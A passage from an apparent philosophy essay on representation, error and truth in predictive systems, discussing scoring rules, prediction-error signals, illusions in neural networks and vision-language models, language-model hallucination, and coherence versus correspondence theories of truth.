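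A scoring rule is *proper* if stating the actual probability gives the best average score. The logarithmic score is proper, and so is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Under the Brier score, the robot averages 0.090 by saying 0.9 and 0.098 by saying 0.99. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more severely. If a robot states a probability of 0 that the lamp is there and it is, the Brier score is 1 but the logarithmic score is infinite.

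Ordinary truth and falsity still apply alongside graded accuracy. If the robot reaches for the object as it would for an apple, it is taking the object to be an apple, which goes further than assigning that a probability of 0.9. This further state is false if the object is the lamp, even if 0.9 was the best probability the robot could have assigned.

When we use any of these scores, we assume that we already know what the hypotheses are about. Wiese helps to explain why with a distinction from Frances Egan. A cash register has states that stand for numbers, and adding 1 and 1 puts it in the state for 2. This is its *mathematical content*. The first 1 is the price of an apple only because of how someone is using the machine, and Egan calls this further content *cognitive*. She thinks theorists assign cognitive content to suit their explanations, but Wiese doesn't accept that it must always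 work that way. The subjective measure depends only on the mathematical content, so it would stay the same if we changed the labels "apple" and "lamp" to "rain" and "snow" and kept the numbers.

This matters for the disjunction problem. If the first hypothesis really meant "apple or lamp", it would be true of the lamp. Kiefer and Hohwy reply that a model with such a hypothesis predicts badly in the long run. Suppose the robot touches the thing twice, and the chance that a touch feels warm depends only on what the thing is. After one warm touch, the model with separate hypotheses gives a second warm touch a probability of 0.62 (1/3 × 0.05 + 2/3 × 0.9), which is a surprise of 0.48. A model with the single hypothesis "apple-or-lamp" can only give it the same average probability as before, 0.135, so its surprise stays at 2.0. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that applying the cruder hypothesis is a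 kind of misrepresentation, and that there is no deep difference between misrepresentation and ignorance.

The example shows that the cruder model misses a real difference, but "it's an apple or a lamp" is still true of the lamp. Similarly, a map that leaves out a footpath is less useful to a walker but can still be right about the roads.

### What "accuracy" means in the free-energy formula

The literature on free energy has its own use of the word "accuracy", which is easy to mistake for the ordinary one. Theorists often write *L* as a difference between two terms:

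$$L=\underbrace{\sum_h q(h)\log p(e\mid h)}_{\text{accuracy}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(h)\,\|\,p(h)\big)}_{\text{complexity}}$$

"Accuracy" here is how well the input fits the hypotheses, averaged using the probability *q* gives each one. "Complexity" is how far *q* has moved from the prior, and neither term refers to what is actually on the shelf.

When the robot has only looked, the accuracy term is −0.223 whatever *q* is, because an apple and a lamp are equally likely to look that way. A robot certain that the thing is an apple therefore gets the same "accuracy" as one certain that it is a lamp, although one of them is wrong. For the warm touch, the term is −3.00 for a robot certain of the apple and −0.105 for one certain of the lamp. If the thing is the apple from beside the radiator, the robot with the false belief has the higher "accuracy". So a report that training improved a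 model's accuracy in this sense means that its hypotheses fit the input better, and a further argument is needed to show that they are more often true.

### Does an error signal represent anything?

An outside observer assigns the scores, but many predictive systems also contain signals that carry prediction errors. One could interpret these signals as the system's own reports of its mistakes, but philosophers disagree about whether they are reports at all.

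The best-studied example is the error in temporal-difference learning, the method the robot in the dark used to correct its estimates. De Font Reaulx describes a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese it didn't expect, so the error is positive and the value the mouse attaches to the sound goes up. Researchers have found that the activity of dopamine neurons tracks this error.

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that a reward prediction error signal represents something about another representation. It represents whether the expected reward was too low or too high, and by how much. This explains why the system should revise its expectation in response. Pain and Mann rely on a version of this argument when they say that error signals are about predictions. Shea's signal concerns a single stored estimate of reward, while theirs concerns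 one of the many predictions a model makes.

In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor denies that error signals represent anything and classes them instead as *evaluations*, which have content but serve a different purpose. A belief is supposed to match the world, and sometimes fails. On this view, an error signal encodes a failure to match in order to improve the model's predictions, and is not itself supposed to match anything.

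Figdor builds on Brian Skyrms's idea that a signal's content is how it changes the probabilities of states of the world. Peter Godfrey-Smith had objected that the receiver of a signal needs the current probabilities, not the changes in them. Figdor answers that a predictive system already has its earlier probabilities, so sending them again would be wasteful. In the lamp example, the warm touch multiplies the probability of an apple by 0.37 and that of a lamp by 6.7. A receiver that already has probabilities of 0.9 for an apple and 0.1 for a lamp can work out the new values from these factors.

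Evaluations can go wrong in their own way, which Figdor calls *misevaluation*. The robot predicted 180 grams and got a reading of 150, so the correct signal is −30. If the signal is −10, it is too optimistic, and the robot lowers its estimate only to 172 grams instead of 156. If the signal is −50, it is too pessimistic, and the robot overcorrects to 140. Figdor thinks misevaluations differ from errors in representations such as beliefs, which are just true or false, because a misevaluation has a size and a direction.

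But a fuel gauge can also read too high or too low by various amounts, and it still represents how much fuel is in the tank. A signal of −10 when the difference is −30 seems to be wrong about the difference in the same way. Shea's reading requires only differences like the one between 180 and 150, which is no stranger than the two numbers, so it doesn't justify Figdor's worry that discrepancies would become a strange new kind of object for signals to be about. Figdor's claim that the signal doesn't describe the apple or the lamp is more convincing.

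The term *error signal* can also mislead. Kiefer points out that in perception, such a signal may reflect a question the system hasn't settled yet rather than a mistake. If four hypotheses each have a probability of 0.25 and further processing raises one to 0.75, the system may simply have resolved an ambiguity. He acknowledges that this is hard to distinguish from correcting an error, since the other three hypotheses must lose probability at the same time.

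## Illusions and hallucinations in trained networks

A network that labels a red lamp "apple" is wrong, but this alone doesn't show that it has an illusion, because the error may occur only in its last stage. In people, an illusion is a wrong appearance that can persist even when they know the truth, as with the Müller-Lyer figure.

To show that a network has something comparable to an illusion, a researcher needs a stimulus that is really there and a network state that normally carries some content, such as "this is moving". The state has to occur when nothing is moving, and the rest of the network has to use it as it would for real motion. The researcher also needs a control, a nearly identical picture that doesn't produce the state, to rule out that the network responds this way to almost anything. These tests don't require the network to experience anything, so people who think perception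 is essentially conscious will accept the word "illusion" only in a loose sense.

### Still pictures that a network expected to turn

Akiyoshi Kitaoka's Rotating Snakes is a still picture in which rings of coloured segments seem to turn. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) tested whether a video predictor would make the same mistake. They used PredNet, a four-layer network modelled on predictive processing, with separate units for predictions and errors. They trained it on about five hours of video from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World.

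The researchers first tested the network on real motion, giving it 20 frames of a propeller turning 3 degrees per frame. The network predicted three more frames, and a separate program measured how the picture shifted between them. The predicted propeller turned in the correct direction. The researchers then gave the network 20 identical frames of a snakes ring, and the predicted ring turned in the direction people report seeing. A control ring, with the same colours in an order that looks still to people, produced almost no rotation. In a picture with four rings, the average shift was 0.081 pixels, compared with 0.013 for the control.

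The experiment meets most of the requirements. The propeller test shows how the network handles real motion, and the control ring shows that the mistake depends on the pattern. There is little evidence that the network uses its prediction, because the predicted frame feeds only the next prediction. The mistake is also about the input, since the network predicted a changed frame when the next frame would have been the same as the last. We can describe that error completely without mentioning a ring, so the experiment doesn't help Li and Zhang show that predictive states are about outside objects.

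Watanabe and colleagues also took their result as support for the idea that prediction causes the illusion in people. Later work has weakened that case. *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network* records that the original training video repeated frames by mistake. The group released a network trained on a corrected version. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, confirmed that the corrected network predicts rotation for the coloured snakes, but found that it predicts none for a grey version that people also see rotating.

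Of ten more PredNets trained on the same video, differing only in their random starting weights, four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one in the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or none. None predicted rotation for the control or the grey snakes, and ten further networks trained on grey video also failed to predict it for the grey snakes. People vary too. In a 1979 study of a related pattern, 41 per cent of viewers saw no motion, reversed motion or alternating motion.

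These results weaken the claim that networks trained to predict will reliably develop human illusions. But the network that predicted rotation in a different direction from the one people see was as mistaken about the next frame as the four that matched people, so a network could have illusions that no person shares.

A system can register illusory motion in the Rotating Snakes image without having learned by prediction. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, obtained the illusion from an array of standard motion detectors whose outputs level off when the signal is strong. Their model also predicts the weak reversed motion that people see at certain shades of grey.

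Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten networks built to estimate motion. Nearly all of them handled real rotation, but only one, called Dual, produced anything like the illusory kind, and it did so when the picture was shifted to imitate a small eye movement. Its estimates matched the direction people see for grey and blue-yellow snakes, often went the other way for red-green ones, and showed almost no rotation for the grey and blue-yellow controls. Dual is in one way a better candidate for having an illusion than PredNet, because its function is to estimate motion. On theories that derive content from function, its output for a still picture can therefore mean, falsely, "this part is moving that way".

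*Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) describes using a predictive network to create new patterns, which people then saw as moving. This suggests that the network had learned something that matters to human vision, though retrained copies don't always learn it.

### Edges that aren't there

In a Kanizsa figure, discs with missing wedges make people see the edges of a shape that is not drawn. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018) showed such a figure to a PredNet trained on video from a car, in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames*. They compared its units with neurons other researchers had recorded in monkeys. On average, units in an early layer responded to the missing edge, one time step later than to a real line. These units also responded more strongly to it than to control figures in which the discs were complete behind a visible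 shape or faced the wrong way.

The researchers measured this preference with an index that divides the difference between two responses by their sum. For the rotated discs, the index was 0.14 in the network's first layer of error units, so the illusion produced about a third more activity than the control. In the corresponding brain area of two monkeys, it was 0.31 and 0.16. The average index was positive in every layer they examined, but statistically significant in only half of the comparisons.

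But these were error units. Extra activity in such a unit could mean "there is an edge here", or it could mean that the network predicted an edge and didn't get one, in which case the unit is correct. The units from which the network makes its predictions also showed a preference, but it was small for the rotated discs. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) comes closer to providing evidence of use, because it examines a different network's decisions and the pictures that its feedback connections reconstructed. It concludes that the network did "see" the contours.

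In Lotter and colleagues' other illusion, the flash-lag effect, whether the network's state is illusory depends on which moment the state is about. A bar flashes in line with a rotating bar, and people see the flashed bar lagging behind. In PredNet's predicted next frame, the two bars were 6.8 degrees apart on average, and the rotating bar moves 6 degrees per step. This is roughly what we would expect if the network moved the rotating bar forward and left the flashed one where it had been. The rotating bar's position was nearly right as a prediction of the next frame, so the gap is an illusion only if the state is about the moment of the flash.

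### Illusions where there are none

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are trained on a great deal of text about famous illusions. A model that calls the Müller-Lyer lines equal may have compared the lines in the picture or recalled the answer from that text.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, separated these possibilities by altering ten illusions to remove the trick. In one, the two Müller-Lyer lines really did differ greatly in length, and in another, the duck-rabbit was simply a duck. He gave a model credit for answering as a person would. Of the eight models he tested, the three leading ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. When he added the words "in the following visual illusion" to the question, they treated all or nearly all of the altered pictures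 as illusions. They also reported illusions in some plain pictures he had intended as controls.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that five models averaged 23.74 per cent on altered versions of six illusions. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent on these yes-or-no questions, so the models were systematically giving the wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the five, did better on the altered pictures (65.91 per cent) than on the originals (42.68 per cent). *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) also reports scores far below chance on altered illusions, alongside near-perfect scores on genuine ones. It suggests that this happens because training data contain many real illusions with captions explaining them, but almost no pictures that merely resemble them.

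Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, added controls without the misleading elements, such as the circles around the discs in the Ebbinghaus figure. They counted an answer as correct only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"). GPT-5's results were:

| Pictures | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
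| With the misleading elements | 91.72% | 4.45% | 87.27 points |
| Without them | 96.55% | 52.24% | 44.31 points |

GPT-5 missed almost half of the changes even without the misleading elements, so part of its problem was seeing small differences. The familiar figure roughly doubled the drop in accuracy, which Sun and colleagues attribute to memory overriding vision. In Claude Opus 4.1, memory and vision seemed to compete, while Qwen models had more basic problems with vision.

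### Is the mistake in the picture or in the answer?

None of these failures is an illusion in the sense of a wrong visual state. A model could encode two unequal lines correctly and still output "they are equal". We would like to know whether anything inside a model represents equal lines as unequal.

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) looked for signs of this in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Watanabe drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions. Some reversed the misleading elements, so that a different line should look longer, and others left them out. He asked about each picture in eight ways, from "which line looks longer?" to stating that the lines are equal and asking which looks longer "even so".

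When he asked which line was *actually* longer, or the equivalent, the models rarely gave the answer that fits the illusion. Sonnet did so less than 1 per cent of the time. When he asked how things *looked*, the models did give illusory answers, even after he told them the truth. Asking how things look invites a model to choose a side, so he also analysed only the answers that chose one. Among these, Sonnet with extended reasoning chose the illusion's side 85 per cent of the time after being told the truth. A fixed preference for "top" or "left" would have given 50 per cent, because the reversed pictures cancel it out.

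For several figures, though, the models' answers depended on the figure's general shape. Their answers described a triangle in at least 90 per cent of cases when the Kanizsa discs faced outwards, an arrangement in which people see no triangle. For the Rotating Snakes, the answers seemed to depend on both the general shape and the pattern of light and dark. The models nearly always classified the control picture as rotating, but Sonnet's answers about the direction of rotation followed the pattern of light and dark 99 per cent of the time on the neutral question.

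This is the best evidence so far that such answers depend on the picture, but it doesn't show that the lines look unequal to the model. A model that has read "the line with outward-pointing fins looks longer" could find the fins in a new drawing and apply the rule, and its answers would change when the fins switched sides. Watanabe acknowledges that his data can't distinguish an illusion from learned descriptions of one.

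The correct answers about the facts are also weaker evidence than they seem. The models detected real differences of 10 per cent, but the pictures with those differences had no misleading elements. In every picture that had such elements, the correct answer was also the textbook answer. Combining fins with a real difference in length, as Ullman did, would have been a harder test.

A better test would be to train a probe to estimate the length of plain lines from the model's activations, then apply it to lines with fins. If the probe estimated two 100-pixel lines at 100 and 108 pixels, and changing the activations it reads changed the model's answers, the mistake would be in the visual state. If it estimated both at 100 pixels and the model's answer still described one as looking longer, the mistake would be in the answer.

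### False statements from language models

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. The models answered fluently, but none gave the right title or year. The researchers also argue that training would produce such errors even if the training text contained no errors.

A language model can produce a false sentence even when its probabilities are as good as its evidence allows. As a rough example, suppose its training data contains nothing from which someone's birthday could be worked out. It does best on the logarithmic score by giving each date a probability of about 1/365. But it generates text by choosing words according to its probabilities, so unless it has learned to answer "I don't know", it will name a date, and that date will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

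Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right then has a better expected score than abstaining. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

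Some of the theory behind this work defines facts by their fit with the training text rather than by their truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that could occur in the kind of document the model learns from. A model trained on Wikipedia then "hallucinates" if it can produce a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one, while Wikipedia's mistakes count as facts. The definition is workable for proving theorems about learning.

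The comparison with perceptual hallucination is loose:

| | Hallucination in perception | "Hallucination" in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Nothing present matches what the person seems to see | A prompt, which the model may have processed correctly |
| Object | Usually none | Often a real person or thing |
| Error | The thing isn't there | The statement is false |
| Experience | Something appears to the person | The definition doesn't require any |
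| Effect of learning the truth | The appearance can remain | The model can give a different answer |

A statement that gives the wrong date for Kalai's birthday is still about a real man, so it resembles a false belief more than a hallucination. A statement about a made-up court case is closer to a hallucination, since there is no real case for it to be about. Some researchers prefer the word *confabulation*, which psychologists use for the false memories that some patients report without meaning to deceive.

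### Signals of truth inside the model

A model's output can be false even when its activations contain evidence against it. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had language models process true and false statements, and trained probes on the models' activations to tell the two apart. The probes' accuracy on topics they hadn't been trained on ranged from 71 to 83 per cent, depending on the model. In 2024 Hadas Orgad and colleagues found cases in which a model repeatedly gave a wrong answer even though a probe could pick out the right one from its activations.

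It is less clear that these probes detect truth. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that such probes could fail on simple negations of their training statements. Orgad and colleagues also found that a detector trained on one kind of task often did poorly on another. A probe may instead detect what people usually write, which is true often enough for the probe to score well. Testing probes on widely believed falsehoods, like the one about the Great Wall, would help show which of the two they detect.

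If a probe finds a signal that tracks truth, the model's false statement would resemble a slip or a bluff more than a hallucination, because part of the system had the right answer. But if nothing in the model uses the signal, it is useful only to the researcher.

### How a system could register its own error

Bickhard thinks a representation is basically an anticipation of what the system could do and what would follow, so a robot that expects an apple but grips hot glass can detect its error without an outside observer. In Krystyna Bielecka's version, which Gładziejewski (2020) discusses in *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?*, the system detects error through inconsistency among its own representations.

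PredNet partly fits this description, since it has units that respond when a frame differs from the prediction. Yet it still predicted motion after 20 identical frames of the Rotating Snakes illusion. A system can register a mismatch without correcting its cause, and the mismatch doesn't show which state was wrong. If a system expects an apple but senses hot glass, the thing may not be an apple, the apple may have been lying near a radiator, or the heat sensor may be broken.

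Hallucinations require a different check, in which the system determines whether a state came from outside or from its own activity. Psychologists call this *reality monitoring*. In an experiment that Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming published in 2023, people imagined a striped pattern while looking for a faint real one in visual noise. They were more likely to report a real pattern when they were imagining the same one, especially if their imagery was vivid. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the brain adds imagined and perceived signals together and treats the result as real if it is strong enough.

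Li and Zhang's simpler solution is to give their machine an extra light that marks recalled signals. PredNet has no such marker. After the 20th frame, the program feeds the network's own prediction back to it in place of a camera frame, and no signal marks the change. If the network had any states about the source of its input, they could not be based on evidence.

Tests of self-monitoring in language models are relevant to both abilities. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked large models how likely their own answers were to be correct, and the estimates were fairly well calibrated on familiar kinds of question. Such estimates anticipate error, though a model could produce them by learning which questions are hard.

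Jack Lindsey's 2025 experiments at Anthropic come closer to reality monitoring. He added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In another test, he inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say that word. It usually called the word an accident, but was more likely to accept it as its own if he had also added the matching concept to its earlier activations. Its answer therefore depended partly on those activations and not just on the text. These abilities were unreliable, and they concern the source of a thought or word rather than its truth.

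### Is perception a "controlled hallucination"?

Seth, who doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, has also popularised the idea that perception is a controlled hallucination, meaning that sensory signals constrain the brain's predictions. Thompson, in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, traces the idea to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz and thinks it is bad philosophy. One of his objections is that it is circular, because if reality is a hallucination, then so are the brains and experiments that support the theory. This objection works against the claim that *reality* is a hallucination, but not against the more modest claim that *experience* is the brain's best guess, because scientists can reach that conclusion by making guesses and checking them against evidence.

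Thompson also argues that perceiving is something a whole animal does in relation to the world, so identifying it with a model in the brain is a category error, like locating a bird's flight inside its wings. Someone who thinks experience represents the world could reply that the brain's model carries the content of perception even though it is the animal that perceives.

The phrase "controlled hallucination" also blurs the distinction between seeing an apple, whose colour affects how things look, and hallucinating one. The same generative model may produce both states, but that does not make seeing a kind of hallucination.

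The word "controlled" marks a real difference between two ways of running a video predictor. Each incoming camera frame can correct the network's state, and this outside correction is lost when the network runs on its own predictions.

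## Truth as agreement among predictions

When a video predictor runs on its own output, each predicted frame becomes the next input, so its predictions always match its input, whatever is in front of the camera. If agreement among a system's own states were enough to make them accurate, this predictor would be perfectly accurate even with its camera disconnected. Li and Zhang therefore need a stricter kind of agreement, in which predictions must match input that the system did not produce. They think accuracy is nothing more than this kind of agreement.

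Li and Zhang offer this view in reply to representationalists, who expect a theory of intentionality to explain accuracy conditions as well as directedness. They argue that people confirm an apple is there by testing predictions, for example by touching it or checking again later. People treat the experience as accurate if such predictions hold up and as inaccurate if they systematically fail. Li and Zhang conclude that truth is "consistency with the subject's broader web of experience and prediction" rather than correspondence with an unknowable world.

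### Testing for truth and being true

This argument could support any of three claims:

- *Coherence is how people test for truth.* They find out whether a perception is accurate by seeing whether it fits their other experiences and predictions.
- *Coherence is evidence of truth.* A perception that fits is more likely to be accurate.
- *Coherence is what truth is.* For a perception to be accurate is simply for it to fit.

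The apple example supports the claim about testing, because people do confirm what they see in this way. But it doesn't show that the tests are reliable, or that passing them is the same as being right. Doctors X-ray a wrist to find out whether it is broken, but a wrist can be broken where there is no X-ray machine. Li and Zhang write that when predictions hold up, "we treat the experience as accurate". This is a claim about testing, so their definition of truth in the next paragraph needs a further argument.

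The claim about evidence is plausible only under certain conditions. Suppose a robot starts with an even chance that the thing on the shelf is an apple or a lamp. It makes three checks, each with a 0.8 probability of giving "apple" if the thing is an apple and 0.2 if it is a lamp. If the checks are independent and all three give "apple", the odds of an apple rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. But if the second and third checks only reread the stored result of the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, although the results agree just as well. If each check gave "apple" half the time whatever was on the shelf, a hundred agreeing results would leave the chance of an apple at 50 per cent.

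Agreement is therefore evidence only when the checks are connected to what is on the shelf, and it is stronger evidence when those connections are independent. C. I. Lewis made a similar point in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. The calculation depends on there being a fact about whether an apple is there, which is a reason to distinguish evidence from truth.

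Gładziejewski explores the claim about evidence in his 2020 discussion of Bielecka's work. He considers the idea that minds acquire and revise representations largely by making them more coherent, which benefits them because coherence tends to increase the proportion that are true. He examines cases from perception, the control of movement, memory and the reduction of cognitive dissonance in which seeking coherence seems to systematically produce false representations. Someone who remembers a dinner, for instance, may fill a gap with what usually happens at dinners. Gładziejewski argues that these are not real counterexamples, because coherence is a guide to truth only "all else being equal". This defence requires truth to be something other than coherence, because if they were the same, greater coherence could never make representations less true.

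### Kant, Mill and the coherence theorists

Li and Zhang arrive at their definition of truth through Kant. They reason that people know only appearances, so truth can't be correspondence with things as they are in themselves, which seems to leave only consistency within experience. But the woman's perception could be accurate because it corresponds to the apple, which for Kant belongs to the world of appearances. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he took it for granted that truth is the agreement of knowledge with its object. Even if the world were unknowable, truth could still be correspondence with it, though nobody could tell whether a state corresponded.

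Kant connected objects with possible experience. He allowed that the moon might have inhabitants whom no one had ever perceived, but said this meant only that people could encounter them as experience progressed. In 1865 John Stuart Mill went further, defining matter as a "permanent possibility of sensation". For Mill, if he leaves a sheet of paper on a table and goes into another room, his belief that the paper is still there amounts to a belief about the sensations he would have if he went back. Philosophers call this kind of view *phenomenalism*.

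Lewis made the idea more exact. He held that a claim about a physical object implies an unlimited number of predictions about experience. For example, the claim that there is a doorknob in front of someone implies that if she seems to see it and seems to reach for it, she will in all probability feel it. This prediction has almost the same form as the rules Li and Zhang's machine learns about its lights and buttons.

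However, phenomenalism is a theory of what claims about objects mean, not a theory of truth. A phenomenalist can say that "there is an apple on the shelf" means that certain experiences would follow certain actions, and that the claim is true if they would. Truth is still correspondence to facts, but the facts are about possible experiences instead of objects. A *coherence theory of truth* is more radical, because it holds that a statement's truth consists in how it fits with other statements or beliefs, whatever the statement means. Li and Zhang's definition of truth sounds like a coherence theory, but the rules their machine learns fit phenomenalism better.

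Brand Blanshard, who defended a coherence theory in 1939, gave an argument that Li and Zhang could use. He said that everyone uses coherence to test for truth, but that we would have no reason to expect the test to work if truth were correspondence with something outside the system. He concluded that truth must itself be coherence. The robot's three checks suggest another explanation for why the test works. They tend to agree when an apple is there because the apple affects each of them, and this common cause explains why coherence can be a good test of something other than coherence. Blanshard could reply that belief in the common cause also rests on coherence. That is probably right, but it concerns how we know about the cause, not what truth is.

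### Chisholm's objection

Roderick Chisholm, who had worked with Lewis at Harvard, published the best-known objection to this kind of phenomenalism in 1948. It depends on the principle that if one statement entails another, adding information to the first can't destroy the entailment. For example, "this is a red apple" entails "this is an apple", so "this is a red apple and it is Tuesday" does too.

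"There is a doorknob in front of her" does not entail "if she seems to see it and seems to reach for it, she will feel it". In Chisholm's counterexample, she is paralysed and suffers from delusions in which she seems to reach for things but never feels anything. There can still be a doorknob in front of her, and she can seem to see it and seem to reach for it without feeling it.

Saying that she will feel it if her arm and nerves are working normally raises the same problem again, because an arm is a physical object too, and a phenomenalist has to translate claims about it into claims about experience. In the robot's case, "there is an apple on the shelf" doesn't entail that reaching will lead to a pressure signal, because the pressure sensor may have frozen. The sensor's condition is a fact about the robot's body, and it might not show up in any signal.

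Lewis responded in the same issue of the journal, in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). His predictions already included the words "in all probability", which a defender can use to answer Chisholm. An apple may feel cool 95 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of the time when it is beside a radiator. These figures are consistent, so adding information can change what is probable without refuting the original claim. But the 95 per cent figure depends on how often apples are beside radiators and how often sensors work, and the statement that there is an apple on the shelf doesn't include this information.

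Li and Zhang mention another rule that might help, the *exception recording principle*. The machine records that light 1 and button A usually lead to light 3, but not when light 2 is also on. This works only when something on the panel reveals the exception, so it doesn't help with a sensor that fails without any sign. Nobody could list every possible exception in advance, either.

A better reply to Chisholm is to stop matching individual claims about objects with individual predictions. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that statements about the outside world are tested against experience together. A generative model works this way if it predicts from two variables, one for the apple and one for the state of the sensor. But when a prediction fails, the model can revise either variable. The New World Encyclopedia's example is wallpaper that looks red, which could be white paper under red light or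 red paper under white light. Moving the paper to the window can settle the matter only if the light there is white. This reply therefore makes it easier for different systems of belief to fit the same experience.

### Errors that nobody discovers

Suppose a woman glances at the red lamp, takes it for an apple and leaves the house. That night a fire destroys the lamp and all other evidence of what she saw, so no prediction based on her glance ever fails. If accuracy depends only on the checks people actually make, her perception was not inaccurate, even though she was looking at a lamp.

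Li and Zhang could say that her perception was inaccurate because checks *would* have failed. If she had walked over and touched the thing, she would have felt hot glass. This is the best version of their view, and it brings them closer to Mill. But the obvious explanation for why she would have felt hot glass is that there was a lamp on the shelf. A phenomenalist has to treat the fact that she would have felt it as basic, along with countless other facts about the bulb, the cord and the view from behind. These facts all fit together exactly as they would if a lamp were there.

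Charles Peirce made a related proposal in 1878, that the truth is the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree. He considered the forgotten facts of history and replied that it was unphilosophical to suppose that enough investigation would not settle a question. But the fire may have destroyed every trace that could show whether the woman's perception was accurate. If so, we can't use Peirce's account to decide whether it was, unless we imagine investigators who were there before the fire, and their agreement would again depend on the lamp.

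### Different systems that fit the same input

Bertrand Russell objected to coherence theories in 1907 with the example of Bishop Stubbs, who died in his bed. Someone could invent a consistent history in which Stubbs was hanged for murder. If coherence with some set of statements were enough for truth, it would be true that he was hanged.

Coherence theorists usually answer that the set must be one that people actually believe, and that it must take account of experience. Predictive systems strengthen this answer because, although a machine can make excellent predictions by keeping its camera pointed at a blank wall, it can't choose what the camera will register once it has chosen where to point it.

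Input doesn't always favour one system over another, though. A disc that is bright at the top looks like a bump to someone who assumes that light comes from above, and like a dent to someone who assumes that it comes from below. Each perception fits the viewer's other assumptions. Gładziejewski (2017), in *The Evidence of the Senses*, calls this kind of justification *conditional*, because a perception is only as well justified as the assumptions behind it.

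He thinks that if people learn rationally from the same world, their assumptions should gradually converge, and perceptions based on the assumptions they end up with would be justified without that condition. Wendy Adams and colleagues found in 2004 that people revise their assumption about the direction of light after touching shapes that conflict with it.

Evidence brings different systems into agreement only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. In the earlier model of the shelf, suppose one robot gives the apple a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. A warm touch is 18 times as likely from the lamp as from an apple. After two independent warm touches, the robots' probabilities for the apple fall to 0.027 and 0.0003, so they nearly agree. The red, round look is equally likely from either object, so after a thousand such looks the robots would still be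 at 0.9 and 0.1. When two hypotheses predict exactly the same input for every possible action, coherence with the input can't determine which is true.

### What it is for a prediction to hold up

Li and Zhang face a more basic difficulty in explaining what makes a prediction successful. Suppose their machine predicts that light 2 will come on when it presses button A, then presses the button, and light 2 comes on. The prediction seems to be correct just because the machine predicted light 2 and light 2 came on. This is the correspondence account again, applied to a light on a panel instead of an apple on a shelf.

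A coherence theorist could say that "light 2 came on" is one more item in the machine's web, true because it fits the other items. Perhaps the machine presses its recall button, and light 2 comes on again. But then either it is a plain fact about the panel that light 2 came on the second time, or that claim needs support from yet another item. Ralph Walker raised a similar problem in 1989 for coherence theories in general. If truth is coherence with what people actually believe, there must be a fact about what they believe, and that fact can't itself consist in coherence.

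A memory fault can make the machine store "off" when light 2 comes on as predicted. The machine then marks its prediction as failed and discards a good rule. We would naturally say that the prediction was correct and the record was wrong, but that requires comparing the prediction with the light itself, not with anything the machine has stored.

Li and Zhang could accept correspondence for lights and keep coherence for apples, because the machine has access only to the lights. They would then have two kinds of truth, separated on the basis of what the machine can check. But if a prediction about a light can be true because of what the light does, it is hard to see why a state about an apple can't be true because of what is on the shelf.

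Whether a prediction has failed also depends on how much noise there is. Hohwy points out in *The self-evidencing brain* that an error that is large in one context may be small in another. Suppose the robot expects an apple to weigh 180 grams and its scale reads 150. If the robot thinks readings typically vary by about 10 grams, the prediction has failed badly. If it thinks they vary by about 100 grams, the reading is consistent with the prediction. A system that expects enough noise can keep almost any belief despite conflicting readings. We can criticise such a system for misjudging how noisy its scale is, but that criticism is about whether its estimate corresponds to the actual scale.

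One might object that the predicted number and the received number are both inside the machine, so a match between them isn't a match with the world. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the received number is. Gładziejewski discusses a similar dilemma about justification, usually credited to Wilfrid Sellars. If sensory states have content, they seem to need justification themselves, so they can't be its foundation. If they have no content, it is hard to see how they can justify anything. Gładziejewski argues that the sensory signal has no content but can still act as a neutral "tribunal" for the generative model, because prediction errors force the model to change.

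Coherence alone can't explain what makes a prediction true, whether or not the sensor's signal has content. If the signal has no content, only the prediction is a representation, so a match between the two isn't coherence among representations. The prediction is correct because of something that happened at the sensor. If the signal does have content, such as "the brightness here is 40", a faulty camera could make it false, and its agreement with a prediction wouldn't make either of them true.

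### A brain that provides evidence for its own model

Like Li and Zhang, Hohwy begins from the fact that a mind can only check its model by comparing its predicted input with its actual input, because it can't compare the model with the world directly.

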